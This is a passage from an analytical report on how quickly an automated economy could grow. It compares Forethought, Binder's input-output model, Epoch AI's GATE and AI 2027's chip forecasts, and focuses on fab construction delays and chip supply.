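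Accounting rules distort the ratio in both directions. The balance sheet lists old fabs at their depreciated value, which is less than the cost of rebuilding them, but it also includes buildings and tools that haven't started production.

A more basic problem is that the 1.2 years is roughly how long TSMC would take to earn the money for a second TSMC. TSMC makes chips, so it would still need to have cleanrooms built and buy lithography machines and other tools from companies with their own limits on production. It already has more money than it is spending on expansion. In the first half of 2026 it spent $27 billion on property, plant and equipment, or 57 per cent of the cash from its operations, and in June it held $98 billion in cash. It may be holding back partly because it doubts that demand will last. Even so, the value of its property, plant and equipment rose by 27 per cent in a year,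 a rate that would double it in about 2.9 years.

With TSMC's ratio, the delay equation gives a doubling time of 1.8 years for a two-year delay and 2.5 years for a four-year delay, assuming that all of TSMC's value added goes into new fabs. If prices are a third lower, the doubling times rise to 2.6 and 3.4 years. A one-year doubling time for fabs would therefore require large productivity gains or much faster construction, and probably both.

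### How quickly growth could accelerate

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shorten as production grows. They base this on experience curves, which describe how the cost of a product falls each time its total past production doubles. If robots and factories cost half as much to make, the same economy can make twice as many, so its growth rate doubles.

Forethought found no trustworthy experience curve for robots, so it looked at other industries. The cost of hardware products halved after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production, and the cost of chemical products after 1 to 10. The figure is 0.2 for Moore's law and three for the whole economy, but these two count doublings of research spending rather than of units produced, so they apply to robots only if research on robots doubles whenever the robot population does. From this mixed evidence, Forethought guesses that the growth rate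 would double after every one to five doublings of the robot population.

That range covers very different futures. Forethought's limit for chip production on Earth is about 17 doublings away. If each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, those 17 take the following times:

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time for 17 doublings, as a multiple of the first | Length of the 17th doubling, if the first takes a year |
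|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 4.8 | 9 days |
| 5 | 7.0 | 40 days |
| No learning | 17 | 1 year |

Even slow learning saves ten years, so learning matters more in the long run than whether the first doubling takes one year or two. But the first row can't hold all the way to the end, because a fab can't be built in eight minutes. The note's own calculation of how far robots could multiply before using up the available energy has the same problem, since the doubling time falls below a second with the fastest learning. Forethought therefore bases its estimate of the maximum speed on biology, and puts the shortest doubling time at days or weeks. Besides fruit flies, it cites rats, whose populations can double in about six weeks in good conditions. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later podcast conversation between Davidson and William MacAskill, also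 discusses the case for weekly doublings and how natural resources might limit growth.

An experience curve measures cost, however, and a factory that costs half as much doesn't necessarily take half as long to build. Cheaper machines let an economy start more factories, but concrete still has to set and engineers still have to qualify the process. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, learning doubles the productivity of capital after every three doublings, and construction always takes one year. Solving the delay equation numerically then gives almost nine years for the 17 doublings, compared with 4.8 if construction speeds up along with everything else.

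Chips became enormously cheaper between the 1990s and the 2010s, but in VerWey's data American fab construction times rose and Chinese ones fell only modestly. AI and robots might build fabs much faster, because they could redesign the building and the tools for speed and test many steps in simulation. But that would change how the industry works, and past experience curves provide no evidence of how large the speedup would be.

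Learning may also be slower for some kinds of capital than for others. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Forethought wrote, so total production could double many times within a few years. The world has been building power stations, mines and fabs for decades, so doubling the total number ever built takes much longer. Forethought acknowledges that any kind of capital with a less favourable experience curve could hold back the rest.

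### What current robot production suggests

Denain and Rivière use actual production figures to estimate how fast ordinary companies with human workers could make robots if demand suddenly became almost unlimited. They leave out robots that build robots, so their estimates apply to the years before Forethought's loop takes hold.

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
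|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid figure anomalous, although it seems to show that one-year doublings are already happening. The growth starts from a tiny base, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing rather than for useful work. Growth is far slower for robotic arms, which have done factory work for decades.

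To estimate how a surge in demand could affect growth, Forethought looked at cases such as American fighter planes in the Second World War and artillery shells after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the annual growth factor for production rose 1.4- to 2.2-fold. Applying that increase to robots gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for the established types. As with Davidson's munitions figures, many of the wartime increases came from converted factories. American synthetic rubber is probably a closer parallel to fabs, since the industry had to build its plants almost from nothing, which took four years even with government money and wartime urgency.

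Components set another limit. Each major joint in a humanoid needs a reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world's entire output of the scarcest types would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is 30 times current humanoid production, but at the present doubling time, humanoid makers would reach it in about two and a half years. Denain and Rivière expect reducer makers' existing plans to at least double output by 2028 and at least quadruple it by 2030. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand surges.

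A new robot factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, with a minimum of six to nine, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant can take six to ten months. If demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, and output couldn't rise far above its existing trend until the new factories opened. Forethought's one to two years is therefore a fair average for a robot factory, and the study supports treating construction as a delay before growth speeds up.

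After that delay, growth could be fast. Denain and Rivière assume that companies would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year when demand surges, and consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible three years later. That is a doubling every six to eight months, faster than Forethought's estimate and without any help from robots. But making 10 million humanoids a year would take only about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, and an industry that small can grow by drawing steel, motors, electricity and workers from the rest of the economy. Forethought's one-year doubling is more demanding because the factories, machines and infrastructure behind the robots must double as well.

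Chip production would be among the hardest parts to double. Denain and Rivière are optimistic about reducers partly because "precision reducers are not semiconductors". Reducer makers work to micrometre rather than nanometre tolerances and don't need cleanrooms, and new suppliers in China are already expanding quickly. No new supplier can enter the market for EUV machines that quickly, and a new fab takes several times as long to open as a Chinese robot factory. In the first years of an industrial explosion, the number of robots could plausibly double every year while the number of leading-edge fabs grew much more slowly.

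## Binder's input-output estimate: an automated economy that doubles in a year

Forethought's factory estimate leaves out the mines, power stations and building firms that factories depend on. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), includes them by tracing what each American industry buys from the others. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he concludes that an economy that needs no human workers could double its physical output about once a year, even without new technology. The calculations are in his longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Part 1 calculates the fastest steady growth rate, Part 2 models the transition from today's economy, and Part 3 considers faster ways to produce the same goods.

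Chips are a very small part of the economy in these calculations, so the estimated doubling time of one year would barely change if fabs were slow to build and ramp up. Slow fabs could still matter a great deal in the first few years.

### Von Neumann's growth problem

An input-output table shows, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into each dollar of aluminium. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the answers to build these tables. The latest detailed set covers 402 industries in 2017, and Binder uses the 398 for which the tables track both the industry and its main product. Companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings and how quickly they wear out.

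In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann published a way to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it puts all its output into making more of itself. In steady growth every industry expands at the same rate g, and the output of each good has to cover three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each good. A gives the materials and services each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. D gives the capital it has to replace each year. B gives the equipment and buildings it needs per dollar of yearly output, so gBx is the new capital that lets every industry grow at rate g. Only one mix of industries solves the equation with positive output of every good, and its g is the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain.

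Binder replaces human workers by adding two industries, robots and data centres. He prices a robot at $30,000 and assumes it does the work of about four people because it runs almost constantly. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and provides the computing for about 130 workers. The figure of 130 relies on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations per second would match a human brain, and his plausible range covers four orders of magnitude.

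### An economy with only machines and chips

Two industries are enough to show how the method works. In this example "machines" includes robots, buildings and all other equipment. Nothing wears out, and all output goes into expansion. The numbers are illustrative:

- Making $100 of machines a year takes $140 of machines and $2 of chips.
- Making $100 of chips a year takes $200 of machines, which are the fabs.

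If m is the yearly output of machines and c the yearly output of chips, steady growth requires:

m = g × (1.4m + 2c)

c = g × 0.02m

Putting the second equation into the first and dividing by m gives:

1 = 1.4g + 0.04g²

The solution is g = 0.70, so the economy doubles in 0.99 years. Chip output is worth only 1.4 per cent of machine output, and the economy puts 2 per cent of its new machines into fabs. Doubling the cost of fabs would raise the doubling time to just 1.01 years.

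### Results for the American economy

The next table shows Binder's results from Part 1 as he adds each cost in turn. It assumes that factories run day and night, with realistic pauses for maintenance.

| Added to the calculation | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and data centres | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
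| Construction lags | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

If factories kept their present working hours, the doubling time with construction lags would be 1.5 years instead of 1.2. Input-output tables for other rich countries give similar growth rates. Replacing fossil fuels entirely would slow growth more than the construction lags do. At the costs expected for 2030, an economy running on solar power and batteries would grow at 0.45 a year before accounting for lags, compared with 0.79 for one running on fossil fuels.

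Binder also says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That figure seems to leave out lags and more expensive mining, since it implies that an economy reinvesting all its output would double in only 10 months. The table's 2.2-year estimate includes both, so it is a better guide to an economy that consumes a large share of its output.

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is a Forethought interview with Binder about the series. A reader who reposted it commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. This is fair for the growth rate, which is a maximum by definition. Binder argues separately that competition would lead countries and companies to actually reinvest so much. If one of two equal countries reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will produce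 about twice as much after two years.

The maximum could also be too low, because American production methods in 2017 were designed around human workers. Part 3 removes offices and other things that only people need, lets AI run every plant more like the best ones, and replaces durable equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. It also lets industries go back to older methods that used more labour and less capital, some of them from 1947. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. The evidence for some of the changes is thin. For instance, the most optimistic limits on how much cheaper equipment could be made are engineering guesses by the AI model Claude.

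### How long a fab takes in the model

Part 1 uses one lag for everything the construction industry builds and another for all other capital, so a fab takes as long as any other factory. The central values are six months for structures and one month for equipment. Binder counts only about half the building time as lag, so six months corresponds to a one-year project. He cites as evidence that most factories take one to two years to build, while Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. He thinks robot crews working around the clock might need only three to six months.

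A lag of L years multiplies the cost of capital by e^(gL), the same factor as in the delay equation. Part 1 reports how the result changes as the lag for structures gets longer. The rows below keep the equipment lag at about five weeks and leave out the extra cost of mining.

| Average lag for structures | Approximate building time | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.75 | 0.9 years |
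| 6 months | 1 year | 0.66 | 1.1 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 0.48 | 1.4 years |

Even if every structure in the economy took four years to build, about as long as C.C. Wei expects a new fab to take, output would still double in about a year and a half. This strongly supports Binder's claim that construction time can't prevent rapid growth in the long run.

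Part 3 models fabs in more detail, giving each type of structure its own building time and adding a "deployment lag" for 19 industries whose plants take a long time to commission, including chipmaking. It also allows 90 days to process an advanced wafer, based on figures from TSMC and Intel. Binder then assumes that advanced AI would remove all regulatory delay and make deployment and wafer processing about three times faster. With these changes, the economy grows at 0.68 a year, slightly faster than the 0.63 in the version with two lags.

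Binder doesn't report what happens if only the fab lag gets longer, and he assumes the threefold speed-up from AI rather than measuring it. That speed-up would shorten Wei's one-to-two-year ramp to four to eight months. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an author who works in the industry, suggests that AI could do a fab's engineering work 100 to 1,000 times faster and its planning about ten times faster. But fabs also depend on technicians who repair and maintain the equipment, so robots would have to speed up that work too. Binder lists the time fabs need to raise their yield among the delays that nobody can eliminate.

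His lags also exclude order backlogs. A power transformer, for example, counts as three months of manufacturing, even though customers wait years for one. Excluding backlogs makes sense in steady growth, since the transformer industry would have grown along with everything else. At the start of an expansion, however, backlogs for transformers and lithography machines are real delays.

### Ten times the cost

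Part 1 finds that, with factories running day and night, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and raises the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. After five years of steady growth, the economy would be about ten times its original size instead of about 52 times. These results don't support Binder's claim in his essay that even a tenfold cost increase would not affect the growth rate significantly.

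The claim may come from the much smaller difference between free labour and the central costs, which adds only about three weeks to the doubling time. Ten times three weeks is about seven months, nearly all of the increase that Part 1 reports. Robots and data centres make up about 2 per cent of output in the central case, which is negligible, but a cost ten times larger is not. Growth is still explosive by any ordinary standard, so the broader conclusion holds.

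A tenfold error is quite possible, because Carlsmith's range for the brain is much wider than that and the first capable AI systems might be inefficient. Binder, replying to comments as djbinder, accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth substantially, but he expects those costs to fall quickly.

### A four-year lag for fabs alone

Cost and delay affect growth differently, and the two-industry example can separate them. Suppose that machines start work immediately in ordinary factories, but machines in a fab produce nothing for four years. The growth equation becomes:

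1 = 1.4g + 0.04g² × e^(4g)

The growth rate falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the doubling time rises from 0.99 to 1.15 years. If every factory had a four-year lag, the doubling time would be 2.7 years. A long lag in a small industry therefore has only a limited effect on steady growth. If builders spread their spending evenly over the four years, the effective lag is about two years and the doubling time is 1.04 years.

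The economy keeps growing this fast by having about ten fabs under construction for each working one. It puts 16 per cent of its new machines into fabs instead of 2 per cent.

The lag slows growth more when chips are also expensive. In the next table, the second row assumes that machine factories need ten times as many chips, and the third row assumes that all machines, including those in fabs, are twice as productive.

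| Case | Doubling time without a fab lag | Doubling time with a four-year fab lag |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.99 years | 1.15 years |
| Ten times as many chips | 1.14 years | 1.62 years |
| Machines twice as productive | 0.50 years | 0.82 years |

The need for more chips and the fab lag each add about two months to the doubling time on their own, but more than seven months together. The third row matters for the faster growth in Part 3, because a delay in one small industry slows growth more when the rest of the economy can double in six months.

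Growth is much slower in the first four years if the economy starts with the mix of machines and chips it would have without a lag, but with no spare chips and no fabs under construction. Chip output can't rise until the first new fab opens. Until then, each year's output adds chips equal to 70 per cent of the original stock, and machine output can grow no faster than the total stock of chips.

| Years after the start | Machine output without a fab lag | Highest possible output with a four-year fab lag |
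|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 16.5 | 3.8 |

*Output as a multiple of its starting level*

After four years the economy is only as large as it would have been after 1.9 years without the lag. The low cost of chips doesn't raise this limit. If machine factories needed only a tenth as many chips, the limit after four years would still be about 3.9 times the starting level, because the existing fabs would also be a tenth of the size. Growth can recover quickly once the new fabs open, since the economy will have had four years to build them with machines it couldn't use elsewhere.

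Having spare chips matters more here than having cheap ones, but the cost estimate is still important for the early years because it determines how far existing chips will go. If the economy began with about 4.3 times as many chips and fabs as its machine factories needed, the lag would not limit growth in the first four years. An economy that already makes chips for phones, cars and ordinary data centres may well have that much capacity to redirect. But if each factory needed ten times as many chips, the same stock would cover less than half of the initial requirement.

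### The transition from today's economy

Binder's own model of the early years, in Part 2, groups the economy into 71 industries and calculates the fastest way to move from the present mix towards the one that grows fastest. The fastest-growing mix has about 16 times today's share of machinery and 11 times that of basic metals. An imaginary planner sets each industry's output and new capital while keeping consumption at or above its present level.

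Machinery and metals double within months because America makes little of them relative to what rapid growth needs. Electricity is the slowest important industry to double, since it is already large and its plants need a lot of capital. Binder uses utilities as a rough measure of the whole economy.

| Share of output invested | Lag for all new capital | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling complete |
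|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | More than 10 years |

A one-year lag therefore adds about three years to the first doubling. This is much more than its effect on steady growth, probably because expansion happens in rounds, and each round has to wait for the one before. Metalworks have to open before machine makers can expand, and machine makers have to expand before the country can build many more power stations.

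The model applies the same lag to every industry, so it can't show what would happen if fabs alone had a four-year lag. It also groups chips with the rest of the electronics industry. When machinery output doubles within months, the model can't represent one kind of machine, such as EUV lithography machines, growing more slowly than the rest.

Under Binder's central estimates, robots would probably need few chips at first. In the model, the robot population passes 20 million in about the fourth year. Running 20 million robots continuously would take about 670,000 of his eight-chip servers, or 5.3 million chips, which existing fabs could probably supply over several years. AI systems doing office work, research and management would need many more, and AI companies would be buying the same chips for training. If robots needed ten times as much computing, they alone would require 53 million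 chips.

### Leading-edge chips, imports and single suppliers

The tables describe the American economy of 2017, well before the present demand for AI chips. Binder has capital data for only about 70 broad industries, and not for chipmaking itself, so he gives each detailed industry the capital intensity of its broader group. His model therefore assumes that chipmakers need as much capital per dollar of output as electronics makers in general, although a leading-edge fab probably needs far more. This error by itself has a small effect. In the two-industry example with a four-year lag, doubling the cost of fabs raises the doubling time from 1.15 to 1.25 years.

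Imports are a more serious problem. The steady-growth calculation assumes a closed economy, so it treats a Dutch lithography machine as something American industry could make with its ordinary methods. The transition model keeps net exports at their present level and requires all additional output to come from American capacity. A real expansion would probably rely on factories in several countries, but giving machine makers more steel and electronics would not be enough to create a second ASML.

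One commenter on Part 1 expected leading-edge chips to be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. djbinder replied that chips are too small a share of capital to hold back an economy already set up for fast growth, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. He added that he hadn't looked into this in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry. The commenter answered that it all depends on whether extra spending can expand such a complicated industry quickly enough, and suggested that the shortage might come after the fourth doubling rather than the first.

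The two-industry example supports Binder on steady growth, but his answer would require ten unfinished fabs for each working one. Those fabs would need a huge number of lithography machines years before they earned anything. Binder's essay makes a similar argument about jobs that AI can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, he writes, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Factories are less flexible than workers. In Part 2, breaking up existing capital and reusing the parts saves a few months at most.

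Another commenter pointed out that EUV machines might be hard to multiply, while chips made with older processes would be much easier. An economy short of leading-edge chips could run its robots on older ones, which would need more chips and more electricity for the same work. This would reduce the delay but raise costs. By Binder's calculations, even if older chips and the robots they control cost ten times his central estimate, the economy would still double in about a year and a half once it reached steady growth.

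## GATE and other growth models: limits on the speed of investment

Binder gives new factories a construction lag. Economists who build growth models more often leave out construction time and use an adjustment cost, which makes investing quickly more expensive than investing slowly. The most detailed example for AI is GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Epoch AI released in March 2025 with a website where anyone can change the inputs. Under its default settings, doubling the world's AI compute in one year costs almost three times as much as doubling it in three. A rich enough economy in GATE can pay this cost and never has to wait for a fab to be built.

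### From investment to automation and back

In *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), investment in chips and research adds to the world's effective compute. Developers use part of that compute to train AI that can do more tasks and the rest to run "digital workers" that carry them out. The extra output pays for more investment. By default, automating every task takes a training run of about 10^36.5 operations, compared with 5 × 10^25 for the largest run at the start of 2025.

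An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and tries to make the average household as well off as possible over time. By default, the planner knows from the start that AI will eventually be able to do everything, which gives it a reason to buy compute long before the compute earns much.

### The cost of adding compute quickly

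In GATE the compute stock, Q, is the number of operations that AI hardware can perform in a year. It changes as follows:

change in Q per year = I_q × H − 0.3 × Q

H is the number of operations per year that one dollar's worth of chips provides. I_q is the value of the new chips at their plain price, before any adjustment cost. The last term removes 30 per cent of the stock each year, for chips that fail or become obsolete. The planner has to spend a larger amount, I_Q:

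I_Q = Q / (χτH) × ((1 + τ × I_q × H / Q)^χ − 1)

The adjustment timescale τ is two years by default. The exponent χ sets how steeply costs rise with speed, and its default is 4. If x is the compute added per year as a share of the existing stock, dividing I_Q by I_q gives the cost as a multiple of the plain price:

cost multiple = ((1 + τx)^χ − 1) / (χτx)

Suppose the existing stock would cost $100 billion at the plain price, and ignore wear for now. Doubling it over three years means growing at a rate of 0.231 per year. With the default values, (1 + 2 × 0.231)^4 is 4.57. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 8 × 0.231 gives 1.93, so the second $100 billion worth of chips costs $193 billion. Doubling in one year means growing at a rate of 0.693, and the same steps give 5.67, so those chips cost $567 billion, or $374 billion more than they would over three years.

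Wear makes both options more expensive because the formula counts replacement chips as new investment. With 30 per cent wear, the multiples rise to 4.0 and 9.9, and even an economy that only replaces its old chips pays 2.3 times the plain price. This is hard to reconcile with how Erdil and colleagues set the plain price, which they based on what buyers were paying for Nvidia's H100 chip during a boom. That price probably already included a scarcity premium, and the model adds another.

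The formula also measures growth in operations rather than in chips. Suppose the world buys enough chips each year to replace the 30 per cent that wears out, and a new design then doubles the operations each chip can perform. Fabs still make the same number of wafers, but in GATE x rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the cost multiple from 2.3 to 4.7, so the same number of chips costs twice as much. A limit on fab capacity should not raise the cost in this case, since many better designs can be made on existing production lines.

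GATE has no separate stock of fabs. The cost of adding compute depends on how much compute already exists, so heavy spending this year makes adding compute cheaper next year. This simplification is reasonable when chips and fabs grow together, but it is misleading when AI companies get their chips by outbidding phone makers, because the stock of AI chips then grows without any new fabs.

### Where the parameter values come from

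*GATE* bases its two-year timescale on VerWey's fab construction times, which average 1.6 to 2.2 years depending on the region. Users can set the timescale anywhere from one to four years.

GATE, however, needs an estimate of how much more a faster expansion costs, and VerWey's sample doesn't show what a company would pay to finish a fab in one year instead of two. Erdil and colleagues use the inverse of the two-year timescale, 50 per cent a year, as the speed of expansion at which costs start to become significant. But in their formula costs rise well before that. At 50 per cent a year, compute costs 3.75 times the plain price on average, and each additional unit costs eight times the plain price. The two-year figure also excludes the time a fab takes to ramp up production.

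The exponent is not based on data. Economists commonly assume that adjustment costs for ordinary capital rise with the square of investment, an exponent of 2. *GATE* argues that chip supply chains are much harder to expand and therefore assumes 4, with a range of 3 to 5. An exponent above 2 seems right, but it could easily lie outside that range, and its value matters a great deal when investment is fast.

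For ordinary capital, which covers everything except compute, the cost is:

I_K = I_k + a_K × I_k² / (2K)

K is the capital stock and a_K is its timescale, which is one year by default, a value based on evidence from whole economies. Charlotta Groth's estimates from British data for 1970 to 2000 put it at about one to three years, and later work by Groth and Hashmat Khan gives anything from 0.1 to 10 years. At the default, doubling the world's ordinary capital in one year costs only 35 per cent more than the base price. Britain's capital stock grew far more slowly than that over those decades, so the data can't be used to test whether the formula holds at such speeds.

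Epoch AI's documentation overstates these costs. It gives an example with quadratic costs and a one-year timescale, in which investing an amount equal to the whole stock in a year wastes about 70 per cent of the money. The formula gives 27 per cent, so the documentation's figure is probably the share that remains rather than the share lost. For compute at the default settings, however, the loss is large, at 63 per cent.

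### Investment and growth under the default settings

The announcement of the model, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), reports that investment in compute could exceed 10 per cent of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. The planner diverts this spending from ordinary capital into fabs, data centres and chips, mostly before AI produces much. While automation is under way, the economy grows by roughly 6 to 60 per cent a year, 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3 per cent. Even with cautious assumptions about research, the world has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

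In GATE's default run, the planner immediately devotes 20 per cent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and attributes it to the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. It recommends treating the results as qualitative rather than as a forecast. Some omissions, such as technological progress outside AI, bias the results downward.

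Adjustment costs evidently don't prevent this rush. They may even lead the planner to start early, because spreading purchases over many years is cheaper when costs rise steeply with speed. Two optional settings make the planner more cautious. One adds uncertainty about whether full automation is possible, and the other makes research less productive, to reflect that companies capture only part of its benefits.

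### Raising or removing the adjustment cost

Neither the paper nor the documentation reports runs with the adjustment cost raised or removed, though Epoch AI has promised a sensitivity analysis. The cost formula gives a rough idea of its first-year effect. GATE starts with 10^28 operations per year of compute for running AI, at 10^18 operations per year for each dollar, so the starting stock is worth about $10 billion before the adjustment cost. The next table shows how much new compute the planner could buy with $200 billion, which is the model's initial yearly spending, and with $20 trillion.

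| Adjustment cost | $200 billion | $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2,000 |
| Lowest in the model's range (exponent 3, timescale 1 year) | 2.9 | 17 |
| Default (exponent 4, timescale 2 years) | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Highest in the model's range (exponent 5, timescale 4 years) | 0.6 | 1.8 |

*Compute bought in one year, as a multiple of the starting stock*

At the default settings, spending 100 times as much buys only four times as many chips. Without the cost, the planner could buy almost 400 times as much compute (a gain of 2.6 OOMs) in a single year for the same $20 trillion. Automation would almost certainly come sooner. The planner would also have less reason to begin early, because it could wait for better chips and then buy them all at once without penalty.

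First-year purchases differ about ninefold between the lowest and highest adjustment costs in the range. That is a large difference for a chip forecast, but small next to the model's range for the compute needed to automate every task, which covers eight orders of magnitude. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's own list of the most influential parameters includes the training requirement, the span of compute over which automation takes place, and the returns to hardware and software research, but not adjustment costs.

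These figures are unreliable because they depend on an odd starting stock, in which the world owns $10 billion worth of AI chips while spending $200 billion a year on them. *GATE* cites estimates of up to 3 × 10^29 operations per year for all AI hardware, then uses a much lower number because developers could not devote all of that hardware to AI training. If the starting stock were 3 × 10^29, the default $20 trillion would buy 1.9 times that stock instead of 5.1 times. Spending $200 billion a year would barely replace the chips that wear out, so AI compute in the model would stay flat during a boom.

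### Why a cost is not the same as a delay

A construction delay of L years also makes fast growth expensive, because it multiplies the cost of capital by e^(gL). The next table compares this multiple with GATE's, again ignoring wear.

| Doubling time | GATE, default settings | Construction delay of 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 6 months | 18 | 32 |
| 3 months | 83 | About 1,000 |

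For doubling times of one to three years, GATE's default cost closely approximates the cost of a two-and-a-half-year delay. That delay is between VerWey's average and C.C. Wei's estimate for a new fab. At higher growth rates, the cost of a delay grows exponentially with the growth rate, while GATE's grows roughly with the cube of the rate. If fabs take years, GATE therefore greatly understates the cost of very fast growth.

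The bigger difference comes at the start. If spending rises 100-fold today and new fabs take two and a half years to build, the extra fabs produce nothing until they are finished, whatever anyone pays. In GATE, the same rise in spending gives the planner four times as many chips immediately. Erdil and colleagues solve the model in one-year steps, but they chose that length for ease of calculation, not to represent building times.

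Some immediate response is plausible because chipmakers can switch production lines from other products. AI accelerators made up less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025, so converting every line to them might have raised their output about fivefold, if packaging could have kept up. A fourfold jump would use nearly all of that capacity. In GATE, expansion could still continue the following year at a cost, whereas the real industry would have to wait for new fabs.

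GATE also treats the adjustment cost as output that the economy uses up. In a real shortage, much of the extra money buyers pay goes to chipmakers as profit, as it recently has at TSMC, and their owners can spend or reinvest it. For the first few years, GATE therefore probably understates how long expansion takes and overstates its cost to the world as a whole.

Automation doesn't change the timescale or the exponent. It helps compute grow by raising output, which leaves more to spend on chips, but a fully automated economy pays the same premium for speed as today's. A user who expects robots to build fabs faster has to lower the parameters manually. *GATE* suggests a similar experiment, in which new fabrication technologies flatten the cost curve. It also lists advanced chip manufacturing capacity, in its conclusion, as a limit that rising investment costs may not fully capture, and proposes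 modelling such bottlenecks directly.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's answer to slow capital build-up

Before they worked on GATE, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu concluded in their 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, that slow capital build-up has too small an effect to matter. This conclusion depends heavily on the form they chose for the lag. Some capital arrives almost at once and some very late, so the cost multiple is only 1 + gL, where L is now the average lag. With an average lag of 2.5 years, the multiple is 1.6 for a three-year doubling, 2.7 for a one-year doubling and 4.5 for a six-month doubling. A fixed delay of 2.5 years gives 1.8, 5.7 and 32. The review's multiples are lower because the economy can rely on the capital that arrives first.

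That is a fair description of an economy that can expand by buying more trucks, laptops and ordinary machine tools, but it fits fabs poorly because no leading-edge fab opens within weeks of the decision to build it. The review also applies one lag to all capital, while GATE gives compute a far steeper cost than everything else. GATE's approach is better for chips.

### Compute in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*

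Tom Cunningham and eight other economists ask a narrower question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses a series of simple models to study how AI might speed up AI research. The paper breaks the overall feedback into separate effects and asks whether together they are strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". The most uncertain is the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and one co-author summarise the paper in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI.

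The note lists shortages of training compute, of compute for running AI, and of experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. It doesn't describe any way for automation to increase chip production, whereas in GATE a more automated economy has more output to spend on chips.

Leaving out that route makes little difference over a year or two, because fabs started in response to better AI would not be running yet. But according to METR's note, none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming, and "an extended and rapid acceleration" can't be ruled out. Over a longer period, AI that helped to build fabs could relieve a compute shortage that had slowed research. The note describes the paper's parameter estimates as very loose and a first draft, so a response from chip production could still be added. The size of that response would depend on the same unknown as GATE's exponent,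 which is how much faster chipmakers can expand when someone is willing to pay for it.

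## How AI 2027, the AI Futures Model and Epoch AI treat chip supply

In GATE, a richer economy buys more chips. Three other forecasts instead start from an estimate of how much compute developers will be able to get, and AI's own progress has little or no effect on that estimate. In AI 2027, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, AI adds only about 5 per cent to the world's compute by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Model, from the same group, leaves out AI's effect on chip supply. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would soon slow because bigger projects take longer, but its calculation doesn't account for AI speeding up those projects.

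### AI 2027's chip forecast

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published AI 2027 in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds the world's largest data centres. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) estimates how many chips such a company could get. He expects the world's AI compute to grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year.

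Dean counts compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used advanced AI chip in 2024. He multiplies the area of AI chips made each year by the computing power of each unit of area:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of AI chips made (millions of H100-sized chips) | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Computing power per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
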